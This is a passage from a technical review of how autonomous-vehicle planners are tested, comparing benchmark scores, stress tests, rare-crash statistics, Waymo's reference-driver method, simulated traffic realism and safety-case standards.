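| Steering at the tested car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

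None of the gain came from scenarios in which another car steered at the tested car. UniAD's forecasts don't predict such a turn, so a planner that relies on them can avoid the other car only by luck. In the largest losses, UniAD's faster planner had already passed when the other car arrived, but the slower textbook planner was still in its path.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look didn't repeat the runs with exact object positions, so it's unclear whether perception or planning caused those crashes.

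Slower driving alone doesn't explain the textbook planner's gain. The planner does start more slowly, and a slow car could score higher just by encountering fewer difficult situations. But its gain was only 4.0 points in scenarios where the textbook planner was more than 1.5 m/s slower over the first 4 seconds, compared with 14.6 points where the two planners' speeds differed by less than 0.5 m/s.

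A more serious doubt is that HUGSIM's score ignores driving direction, so planners lose no points for using the oncoming lane. nuPlan does penalise this, and Look found that searched paths cut corners through the oncoming lane there. The planner that scored best on HUGSIM scored 81.6 on nuPlan's ordinary scenarios, against 90.0 for a lattice planner that followed the map's route. Some of the HUGSIM gain may come from manoeuvres that an oncoming driver would object to. HUGSIM also adds only cars, so the results have little bearing on pedestrians or cyclists, and the study tested only one end-to-end model.

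### Ordinary and hard scenes, replayed and reactive traffic

Look's nuPlan comparison, which combines new results with published ones, shows how much a score depends on the version of the test.

| Planner | Ordinary, replayed | Ordinary, reactive | Hard, replayed | Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| PLUTO (learned, with rules) | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |
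| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement (learned, with rules) | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| Lattice on the map's route (textbook) | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Hybrid A\* with optimisation (textbook) | 81.6 | 84.0 | 65.6 | 72.9 |

With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores 27.7 points lower on hard scenarios than on ordinary ones, and the purely learned Diffusion Planner scores 13.9 points lower. The hard set consists of scenarios chosen because they are difficult for PDM-Closed, so Diffusion Planner's smaller drop is not clear evidence that learning works better. A set built from Diffusion Planner's failures might well have reversed the result.

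On the hard set, switching from replayed to reactive traffic raises PDM-Closed's score by 10.1 points and lowers Diffusion Planner's by 6.8. Reactive drivers can brake for the car, which helps planners whose timing differs from the recorded human's. They also drive differently from the people a learned planner imitates, which may be what hurts Diffusion Planner. The table doesn't contain enough evidence to confirm either explanation. The ranking also changes with the type of traffic, as PLUTO leads the hard set with replayed traffic but comes third with reactive traffic.

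Reactive traffic is usually the better test for a planner that has to merge or turn across other vehicles, but it can penalize a planner too little for pushing in, as with the self-play policies described earlier.

The planners also received exact object positions for every nuPlan score in the table, so these scores don't reflect perception errors. The lattice planner was the best of Look's sixteen planners on nuPlan, but with UniAD's perception it beat the learned planner by only 2.8 points. Other differences between the benchmarks contributed to the small margin, so it doesn't isolate the effect of imperfect perception.

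### When open-loop and closed-loop results disagree

Two collision tests can rank the same planners in opposite orders, even on the same open-loop benchmark. On nuScenes, Look's lattice planner had a path error of 0.735 metres, against 0.947 for UniAD's planner. Its plans collided less often than UniAD's by one common collision test (0.14% against 0.53%) but more often by another (0.75% against 0.28%). Most of the collisions in the second comparison came from two scenes with a stationary car, where the second test, which is coarser, puts the car's outline in the wrong place.

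The disagreement with closed-loop driving is larger. Gao and colleagues tested six released end-to-end models on 269 turns from HUGSIM and two similar simulators. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores close to a human driver's, and their plans for NAVSIM's turns succeeded 86–95% of the time. When the same four drove the simulated turns themselves, they passed 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

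In nine out of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle, so unresponsive traffic can't be the main cause. Most often the car left the road or ran into something beside it. Gao and colleagues found that rotating a car by 4° as it entered the junction could make a model fail a fifth to a third of the turns it had otherwise passed. They then corrected the direction of each plan in 71 failed turns, and the car completed 36 of them without incident. When they instead rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction, it completed only 3. As with the drift described earlier, an open-loop test doesn't detect this weakness.

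In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) show that training can improve one kind of result, path error or collisions, without improving the other. They trained two planners on 100 artificial near-crashes, each paired with a path that avoids the collision. They then measured path error on 20 new scenes of the same kind, and collisions in 2,000 closed-loop runs on *NeuroNCAP* (2024), a benchmark that puts the car on a collision course.

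| Planner | Path error after 3 seconds | Closed-loop collisions |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 16.77 m → 1.99 m | 66.7% → 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | 1.97 m → 2.39 m | 52.7% → 28.2% |

By path error, the training greatly improved UniAD and made SparseDrive slightly worse. The collision rates support the opposite conclusion. Path error also penalises safe alternatives to the reference path. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Its training method gave the planner DiffusionDrive its lowest closed-loop collision rate, but three rival methods did better on an open-loop test with attacking cars.

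*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of the gap. The first is that simulated images differ from the real ones planners train on, but this could largely be corrected. *BridgeSim* attributes most of the remaining gap to training that scores a whole plan at once, even though a real car drives only the first part of each plan before making a new one. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than a single plan.

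### Stress tests

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, edited hazards into real nuScenes images, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. There are 3,181 edited scenes covering 21 kinds of hazard. The recorded human path may now run straight through the hazard, so the benchmark measures clearance instead:

$$\text{HCC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-u_i)\,\min\!\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{\text{safe}}},\,1\right)$$

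Here $u_i$ is 1 if the planned path enters the hazard area and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the path's closest distance to that area, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required distance. If the required distance is 2 metres, a path that passes 1 metre from the area scores 0.5.

The best of the seven planners had a compliance score of 21.03%, and the worst, DrivoR, scored 4.86%. Every planner entered the hazard area in more than 78% of scenes. Gao and colleagues report a NAVSIM score of 93.7 for DrivoR and 94.6 for the human driver, so DrivoR did poorly here despite scoring almost as well as a human on routine scenes.

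ExceptionDrive is an open-loop test, so its 78% isn't a crash rate. A car that replans every tenth of a second might brake as it got closer to the hazard. Still, the planners were given each scene with and without the hazard, and adding it moved their planned positions by only 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average. This is good evidence that they often failed to respond adequately to what was in the image.

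Closed-loop stress tests also reveal large weaknesses. Bao and colleagues built NavSafe-∞ (2026) from 280 scenarios covering 28 kinds of safety event. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. The gap may not be due to planning alone. Look points out that rule-based planners that beat learned ones have typically received exact object positions and a detailed map. *AutoAgent0* reports that on another benchmark, Fail2Drive, seven driving models lost an average of 16.3% of their performance in unusual situations.

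An average score can also rise while safety gets slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues found a way to pick the most promising of several candidate paths before the planner had finished refining them. They tested it with Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving model, on 100 simulated scenes with three runs each. With one camera, the mean score rose from 0.231 to 0.283 and the collision rate from 13.33% to 13.67%. With four cameras, the score rose from 0.538 to 0.570 and the collision rate from 4.00% to 4.67%.

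In 300 runs, those increases amount to one and two extra collisions, which could easily be chance. The cars also left the road less often and made more progress, which helps explain the higher scores. The results suggest that the method improved progress, but it hasn't been shown to reduce collisions.

### Where learned planners do better

*CaRL* reports the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed on nuPlan with both replayed traffic (93.9) and reactive traffic (93.1). For that version, the team changed the training reward to match the trade-offs in nuPlan's score and doubled the amount of training. The CaRL version in Look's comparison scored 91.3 and 90.6, below PDM-Closed. Rule-based planners also benefit from optimising the metric. PDM-Closed chooses among its proposals using a function close to nuPlan's score, and Look tuned the textbook planners against the official score on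 84 training scenarios.

On NAVSIM, *DriveZero* (2026) reports a score of 95.8 for a planner trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 94.8 for the human driver and 89.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. The learned planner received exact object positions for this test. The result is strong evidence that learning can beat hand-written rules at producing four-second plans that satisfy the scoring formula, but much weaker evidence that the planner drives better than a person.

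Learned models also lead on HUGSIM. WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, above the best textbook planner's 41.8. In the extreme tier, DriveZero scored 28.7 and the textbook planner 13.0. This suggests learning may help most against attacking cars, where the textbook methods gained nothing. However, DriveZero ran on a different version of the simulator, and UniAD's overall score varies from 25.7 to 34.5 between versions. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of learned and hand-written planners. Look's nuPlan table gives some support for combining them, since adding rule-based refinement to Diffusion Planner improved its scores in all four columns.

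### Questions to ask of any score

- What would a planner that sees nothing score? *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested a planner without cameras on HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes. It scored 32.2, against 36.4 for the camera-based version, so a camera-based planner's score there is weak evidence that it responds to what it sees.
- Did the same team run both planners on the same version of the test? SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP before extra training is 52.7% in *CriticalScenes* and 28.0% in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. Comparing one paper's "before" with the other's "after" would be meaningless.
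- Did the developers choose the model by its test results? Theocharous and colleagues used the SparseDrive version from the second of five training rounds because closed-loop performance peaked there. This may make the improvement look larger than it would be on a fresh test.
- Do the developers have a home advantage? In the tests by Gao and colleagues, five models that had been developed on one of the simulators passed 64% of the turns there, on average, and 36% on the other two.
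- How many scenarios scored zero? A planner that scores 90 in every scenario has the same mean as one that scores 100 in nine and crashes in the tenth. *nuPlan-R* (2025) therefore also reports the share of scenarios with a score above zero, and the share in which every core measure is above 0.5.
- Does the total hide a basic manoeuvre? WA-JEPA and another model, garage, both scored 46 on HUGSIM in the tests by Gao and colleagues, but WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns and garage 51%.
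- Which violations cost nothing? The turn test ignores red lights, for example, because its purpose is to find out whether a car can steer through a junction.
- How much driving does the score cover? At about 100 seconds a run, all 436 HUGSIM scenarios amount to at most 12 hours, far too little to measure how often rare crashes happen.
- Who had to brake or wait to make the score possible? Only results that include forced braking and blocking time can answer this.

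## Testing for rare failures before deployment

Public benchmarks cover a few hours of driving, but a person who drives 12,000 miles a year may crash only once in 28 years. To measure events this rare, testers need either a very large number of test miles or a way to make dangerous situations more common without distorting the result.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car drives $N$ miles without a crash. If crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

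$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

A higher rate would make the clean record even less likely, so the tester can rule it out with 95% confidence.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a human rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles, taken from Michigan crash records. To show that it crashes no more often than that, an automated car must drive 1 million miles without a crash, or about 1.6 million with one. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving the first million miles without a crash, and even a car with a tenth of their crash rate has a 26% chance of crashing in that distance.

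Testing for fatal crashes requires far more driving. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016. They found that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Changing the planner may mean driving many of those miles again.

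Benchmarks are orders of magnitude too small to test for rare failures. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a test set of 2,636 scenarios of 8 seconds each, built from nuPlan recordings. That is 5.9 hours of driving, or about 176 miles at a steady 30 mph. Completing those miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above one per 59 miles, which is about 5,700 times the human rate.

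The arithmetic applies to ordinary driving, but benchmark designers often choose difficult scenes, which reveal failures faster. Testers cannot estimate the crash rate on the road from the rate in these scenes unless they know how much more common the difficulties are in the test than on the road.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for having done so. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in ordinary traffic, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $c(x)$ the probability that the car crashes in it. Then

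$$P(\text{crash})=\sum_x P(x)\,c(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x)$$

The tester can therefore draw situations from $q$, provided that each crash counts as $P(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1.

Suppose an aggressive cut-in happens in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and the tester includes one in every 10 test runs. Each crash that follows a cut-in then counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a crash. If the car has 20 such crashes in 1,000 test runs, the estimate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 2 crashes per 100,000 ordinary runs. Without this weighting, the tester would report 2 per 100. The tester would need about a million ordinary runs to see 20 such crashes.

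The method is this efficient only for dangers the tester has made more common. The other 900 runs contain no aggressive cut-in, and a single crash among them would count as 0.9999/0.9 = 1.11 crashes, raising the estimate from 2 to 113 per 100,000. By the 3/N rule, 900 crash-free runs rule out only a crash rate above about 1 in 300, so the low estimate depends heavily on the car having no unexpected weakness in ordinary traffic.

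Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, apply importance sampling to whole laps of simulated city traffic. At each time step, their software multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby driver might make by the probability that it will cause a crash with the tested car. It then picks the vehicle with the highest total across its manoeuvres and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the other vehicles drive normally. The weight of a lap is the product of the corrections at every step, so two manoeuvres that are each made 1,000 times more common give a weight of one in a million.

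Importance sampling concentrates testing on situations where a crash is more likely. Testers don't know in advance which situations those are for the tested car, so they estimate them with a model of human driving. The crash rate, once corrected for this oversampling, is still right on average over many repetitions. But a learned planner may fail in situations that a human would handle easily, and finding those failures takes nearly as many laps as it would without importance sampling.

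### The Michigan assessment

Liu and colleagues used these methods to test Autoware Universe, open-source driving software popular with researchers. They ran it in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with a speed limit of 30 mph, in daylight and without rain. The software received exact object positions, so perception errors could not affect the results.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills related to crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. The test runs each of its 783 cases three times, and a collision in any run means failing that skill.

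The testers grade most cases by comparing how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision with how hard people brake. For cut-ins, they used 11,701 recorded examples. A case is low-risk if it requires between 0.27 and 1.96 m/s² of braking, medium-risk up to 4.41 and high-risk up to 7.06. About one driver in ten braked harder than 1.96 m/s², and one in a hundred harder than 4.41. The testers leave out trivial and impossible cases and choose more from the high-risk range.

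| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a cut-in | 36 | 0% |
| Follow a car | 40 | 0% |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Pass a stopped car partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% |
| Make an unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% |
| Respond to a car turning right | 72 | 2.8% |
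| Merge into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Make a right turn | 37 | 32.4% |
| Respond to a car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Respond to a car turning left across its path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Respond to an oncoming car drifting into its lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |

Autoware passed six skills and failed eight. The pass-or-fail result does not distinguish the left turn, with 7 collisions in 273 runs, from the pedestrian test, with collisions in nearly four fifths of runs. Autoware passed the cut-in test with 108 runs without a collision, but by the 3/N rule it could still collide in up to 2.8% of such cut-ins. The true limit is higher, because repeating a case three times gives less information than running three different cases.

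Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to a pass, but the confidence level depends on a car that passes one case also passing similar ones. That is doubtful for a learned planner, given how much a 4° rotation mattered in the turning tests described earlier.

The test also grades how cautiously the car avoids each collision, on a five-step scale: aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative and ultra-conservative. For example, a car that enters a crosswalk less than 1 second after a pedestrian has left it is graded aggressive, one that waits 1.5 to 2 seconds is normal, and one that waits 5 seconds or more is ultra-conservative. When different measures give different grades, the most aggressive grade is used. The researchers took some thresholds from traffic rules or published studies and chose others for this test.

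Autoware over-reacted to the other vehicle in 81% of cut-in runs, usually ultra-conservatively. It also kept an ultra-conservative distance throughout steady car-following. Both behaviors burden the traffic behind in ways a collision count wouldn't measure. But when a car drifted over from the next lane, Autoware responded aggressively in 51% of runs and ultra-conservatively in 32%.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps through simulated traffic with dangerous manoeuvres added. After correcting for the added manoeuvres, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The comparison isn't exact, because crash records leave out many minor collisions and the simulator counts even those below 5 mph. Under-reporting could plausibly make the human rate look a few times lower than it is, but not 1,000 times lower.

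The laps also revealed specific faults:

- After moving aside for a car entering a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck. The developers fixed this after the testers reported it.
- Autoware relied on its right of way at roundabouts and did not respond to an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path.
- At one junction, it stopped on a green light and blocked the traffic because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going.

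These look like the faults of hand-written software, and Autoware's standard planner is mostly hand-written. It combines separate modules for junctions, crosswalks and other situations with numerical optimisation of the path. The junction module uses right-of-way labels that people add to the map. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about learned planners, and it doesn't show that hand-written planners are generally this unsafe. The testing method is more relevant to learned planners because it found the faults without using knowledge of the software's internal design.

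The team also tested a learned system, version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, on the real track. The Tesla passed all five tests in which a dummy car turned left across its path and all five in which a child dummy crossed away from a crosswalk. Autoware had collided in more than half of its simulated runs in both situations, so the Tesla probably handles them better. But ten passes rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and Tesla has since released much newer versions.

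### Waymo's reference driver

A developer can ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the same collision, instead of estimating a crash rate. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo does this. Its reference driver is a model of an unimpaired person who is watching the conflict as it develops. Real drivers all look away at times, so no human performs at this level consistently.

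The most important part of the model is its response time. A fixed delay would be simple, but people respond faster when a danger becomes obvious quickly. The model therefore uses the ramp-up time, which runs from the first surprising sign of a conflict to the point at which the conflict is clear. For a car braking ahead, the first sign might be an unexpected brake light, and the conflict becomes clear once the car is visibly growing larger at a certain rate. A fit to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes involving attentive American drivers gives, in seconds,

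$$t_{\text{response}}=0.63+0.47\,t_{\text{ramp-up}}$$

The reference driver responds after 0.87 seconds if the ramp-up takes 0.5 seconds, and after 2.04 seconds if it takes 3. At 15 m/s, the car travels 13 metres before the driver responds in the first case and 31 in the second. Ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation between drivers' response times, but using it is still better than assuming a fixed delay. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) cites a case in which a reference model with a fixed reaction time started braking later than real drivers did in near-misses. Such a model would set too low a standard for an automated car.

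Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the constant of 0.63, which gives the reference driver faster reactions. It uses a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. Kusano and colleagues also run the model with braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and count only the best result. This gives the model an advantage over a human, who has to choose without knowing the outcome.

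Waymo ran its driving software through more than 13,000 simulated scenarios before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. It sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, then combined those groups into two larger ones, one for vehicles and the other for pedestrians and cyclists. The software met the passing standard, which was to do at least as well as a reference driver in every group on both the number of collisions and the number of serious injury events. An event counted as serious if the predicted probability of a serious injury was at least 5% for a collision between vehicles, or 1.5% for one with a child on foot.

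Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists, but a group's total can still hide failures within it. Suppose the reference driver collides in 60 of 400 cut-ins and the automated car in 55. The car passes even if 20 of its 55 collisions happen in scenarios where the reference driver avoids a collision. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require the car to outperform the reference driver in every scenario. A reviewer should still look at those 20 collisions separately, because they may share a cause.

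The collision count also leaves out impacts to the rear of the car and impacts while it is stationary. The test does not estimate the risk that an emergency manoeuvre creates for other people, such as a driver behind who cannot stop in time. A planner that brakes too hard and too often could therefore pass, and detecting it would require a separate measure of over-reaction.

In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the earlier software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new version braked harder and earlier, which led to more simulated collisions, although it still met the standard. Waymo examined the scenarios, judged the new behaviour more conservative and made no further changes. A reviewer who compared only the collision totals might have rejected the more considerate version.

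### What the scenario library leaves out

A scenario test can cover only the situations in its library. To check its library for gaps, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on test drives in which a human driver had taken over. The library had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. The Zoox recall described earlier involved a similar situation, a car edging out of a driveway. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but finding so many gaps in a library built over years is a good reason to keep comparing libraries with new driving.

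A larger omission in Waymo's collision avoidance test is conflicts that the car itself starts. Every scenario begins with a surprising action by someone else, so adding more of the same kind would not fill this gap. If the planner turns left in front of an oncoming car, the oncoming driver has to respond. A planner could react to other people's mistakes better than any human and still make that turn regularly. Waymo uses other methods to look for such problems, including simulated driving based on its road recordings.

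Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, distinguish the ability to stay out of conflicts from the ability to avoid a collision once in one. They measured only the second, using reconstructions of fatal crashes from ten years in Chandler, Arizona. In the 16 conflicts that the simulated car entered, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the reference driver prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two crashes could easily be chance, but Waymo's software also had a lower injury risk than the reference driver in every simulated event. This is reasonable evidence that the software responds well to other people's dangerous mistakes, but it doesn't show how often the software makes dangerous mistakes itself.

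In June, Waymo (2026) announced a newer reference driver, ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. The earlier model mainly determines when a driver responds, while ReD also determines whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both. ReD needs no human labelling, so it could run on thousands of scenarios automatically. Waymo also reports that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts, which the older test leaves out.

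*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying research model, which simulates several possible futures for the other vehicle and at first favours those in which it obeys the rules. As the other vehicle departs from these expectations, the model accumulates evidence that the simulated driver's current plan is unsuitable. Once the evidence reaches a threshold, the model searches for a new plan that balances collision risk against harsh braking, lost speed and leaving the lane.

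The model was compared with human data on a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car turning right without giving way. It reproduced many of the human patterns, including some failures. When an oncoming car headed straight for the driver at a medium angle, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. A test that required an automated car only to match this model would accept one that crashed just as often. When the oncoming car entered the lane only slightly, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did, so it would be too lenient a standard in that case.

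All three comparisons involve conflicts that another road user starts. They support using the model to judge emergency responses, but there is much less evidence for using it to judge whether a planner should have started a turn. A test of that decision has to let the planner choose its own gap, as the Michigan left-turn test and laps through traffic do.

### Whether simulated people respond realistically

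When the planner chooses its own gap, the result depends on how the simulated drivers react. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the automated car's recorded path, for example by making it turn in another direction or stop suddenly. They checked that the new paths were physically possible and that they put pressure on other road users to respond. When the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one collision occurred in 83% of the scenes.

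Six learned traffic models then controlled the surrounding vehicles. The table gives the average number of vehicles per scene that hit the automated car and were at fault. In the usual realism test, the traffic model also controls the automated car.

| Traffic model | Average distance from recorded paths | Collisions when the model controls every vehicle | Collisions when the automated car takes its own path |
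|---|---|---|---|
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |

All six models collide less often than replayed traffic, which has 0.98 collisions per scene. But the three models that stay closest to the recordings collide 11 to 15 times as often once they no longer control the automated car. Part of the increase is due to harder scenes, but these models still produce about one at-fault collision for every seven scenes, even though the researchers tried to choose conflicts that the other vehicles could reasonably avoid.

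MTR is the least accurate at reproducing recorded paths, yet it collides almost as rarely as the best models. It has more near-misses than they do, so accuracy matters somewhat, but a good realism score doesn't guarantee good reactions. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) also reports that the usual measures of distance from recorded paths correlate poorly with the quality of closed-loop simulation.

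Learned driver models probably make their worst errors in emergencies because, as Schumann and colleagues point out, collision avoidance is rare in the recordings used to train them. But a planner test depends most on what the simulated drivers do in those moments. If they react too late, the planner gets into crashes that real people would have prevented. If they react instantly, a planner that pushes into small gaps looks safe, as in the earlier merging example.

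Testers can vary the kind of driver as well as the reaction time. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests planners against four types of simulated traffic. Its traffic models can also produce cautious drivers who consistently yield at intersections and aggressive drivers who go first.

In the Michigan team's simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the recorded rate of 3.00. This match is not fully independent evidence of realism, because the team had tuned the simulation to crash records. The simulated drivers sometimes make errors, such as failing to notice a nearby vehicle, and the team adjusted how often each error occurred until the mix of crashes resembled the real one.

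A simulation can also match the real crash rate because two errors cancel out. Suppose real drivers make a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and nearby drivers fail to prevent a crash 3% of the time, which gives 3 crashes per million miles. If simulated drivers make twice as many mistakes but nearby drivers fail to prevent a crash only 1.5% of the time, the crash rate is the same. A planner that relies on other drivers to brake would then do better in the simulation than on the road. To detect this, testers would need to compare simulated near-misses, reaction times and braking, as well as crashes, with recordings of real traffic.

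## Making the safety case and obtaining approval

By the time a planner is ready for release, its developer may have millions of simulated miles, a few hundred test-track runs and several months of supervised driving. None of these is enough on its own, so the developer has to explain in the safety case how the evidence fits together and why the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

### From evidence to an argument

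In a safety case, evidence supports each sub-claim, and an argument explains why the sub-claims together justify the main claim. Every step depends on assumptions, for example that test traffic resembles traffic in the operating domain.

A "defeater" is safety engineers' term for a doubt that would undermine a step in the safety argument. For example, the simulator may have had a bug, or the case may lack a sub-claim about pedestrians. Developers need to record these doubts and how they addressed each one. Otherwise, a case looks equally strong whether or not anyone searched for problems.

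### A safety case for one left turn

Suppose a developer claims that its planner behaves acceptably at unprotected left turns, in daylight on dry roads, with oncoming traffic at up to 15 m/s. The developer divides this into three sub-claims, with illustrative limits:

- Crashes: the car's turns lead to fewer than one crash per million, which this example takes as the rate for careful drivers.
- Burden: in fewer than 1 in 1,000 turns, the car makes another driver brake by more than 1 m/s² or makes a pedestrian stop or step back.
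- Waiting: the car keeps to the limit suggested earlier, a median wait of at most one and a half times that of careful drivers at the same junctions.

| Sub-claim | Simulation | Track | Road | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Millions of turns with reactive drivers | Turns in front of dummy cars, to check sensing and braking | Count of dangerously short gaps accepted | Real drivers brake later than simulated ones |
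| Burden | Estimate of how each driver would have moved without the car | Check of how accurately the car measures other cars' braking | Forced braking and interrupted pedestrians per turn | Wary drivers slow down early and gently, so the count misses them |
| Waiting | Gaps refused in busy traffic | Little to add | Waits compared with those of careful drivers | Rare but very long stops barely change the median |

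A test fleet of 50 cars, each making 40 such turns a day, completes 2,000 turns a day. By the 3/N rule from the previous section, 3,000 turns without a violation would support the limit on burden. The fleet could finish those in a day and a half, although a longer test would cover more kinds of traffic. Supporting the crash limit in the same way would take 3 million crash-free turns, or just over four years.

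The developer therefore has to rely on simulation to estimate the crash rate, and the weakest assumption is that simulated oncoming drivers react like real ones. Suppose the planner accepts a dangerously short gap once in 20,000 turns. If simulated drivers fail to prevent a crash 1% of the time, the simulation produces one crash per 2 million turns, which is half the limit. If real drivers fail 10% of the time, the true rate is one per 200,000, or five times the limit.

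Counting the short gaps the planner accepts on the road makes the argument depend less on that assumption. If the fleet completed 300,000 turns, which would take 150 days, without accepting a short gap, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the planner accepts them less than once in 100,000 turns. The crash rate would then be within the limit even if real drivers failed to prevent a crash 10% of the time. The developer can get this count from supervised driving if it includes every short gap the car would have taken had the safety driver not intervened.

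To address the doubt about waiting, the developer should add a separate limit on long stops to the sub-claim, such as the 120 seconds that California's regulator uses. If 1 turn in 100 ended in a two-minute stop, the median would hardly change, but drivers behind the car would notice.

### What the technical standards require

Five technical documents guide developers in building a safety case, but none sets a maximum crash rate or a minimum gap for a left turn.

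- ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a planner misjudging a gap although every sensor works. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger such mistakes, including conditions nobody has yet identified. They choose their own acceptance criteria and decide when they have searched enough.
- UL 4600, first published in 2020, is about the safety case itself. It lists topics the argument must address, including machine learning, and requires an independent assessment. Developers have to propose and justify the performance limits and the amount of testing.
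- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. For a learned planner, developers must derive safety requirements for the model, show that the training and test data suit the operating domain, and keep checking the model in use. The choice of metrics, and of how much data is enough, is theirs.
- ISO 34502 (2022) describes how to derive test scenarios systematically and identify the crashes that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. Developers have to justify the driver model and the range of each scenario. The standard leaves out the efficiency of traffic flow, so it gives little help with the sub-claim on waiting.
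- ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. It helps developers connect evidence about the planner with evidence about sensing, braking and operation. They still have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

A developer could follow all five and still choose a poor limit. If the developer counted only braking above 3 m/s² as a burden, the rude left turn described earlier would pass every time, because the oncoming driver needs to brake at only about 1.9 m/s².

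### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It comes in two versions with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries with other systems. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks.

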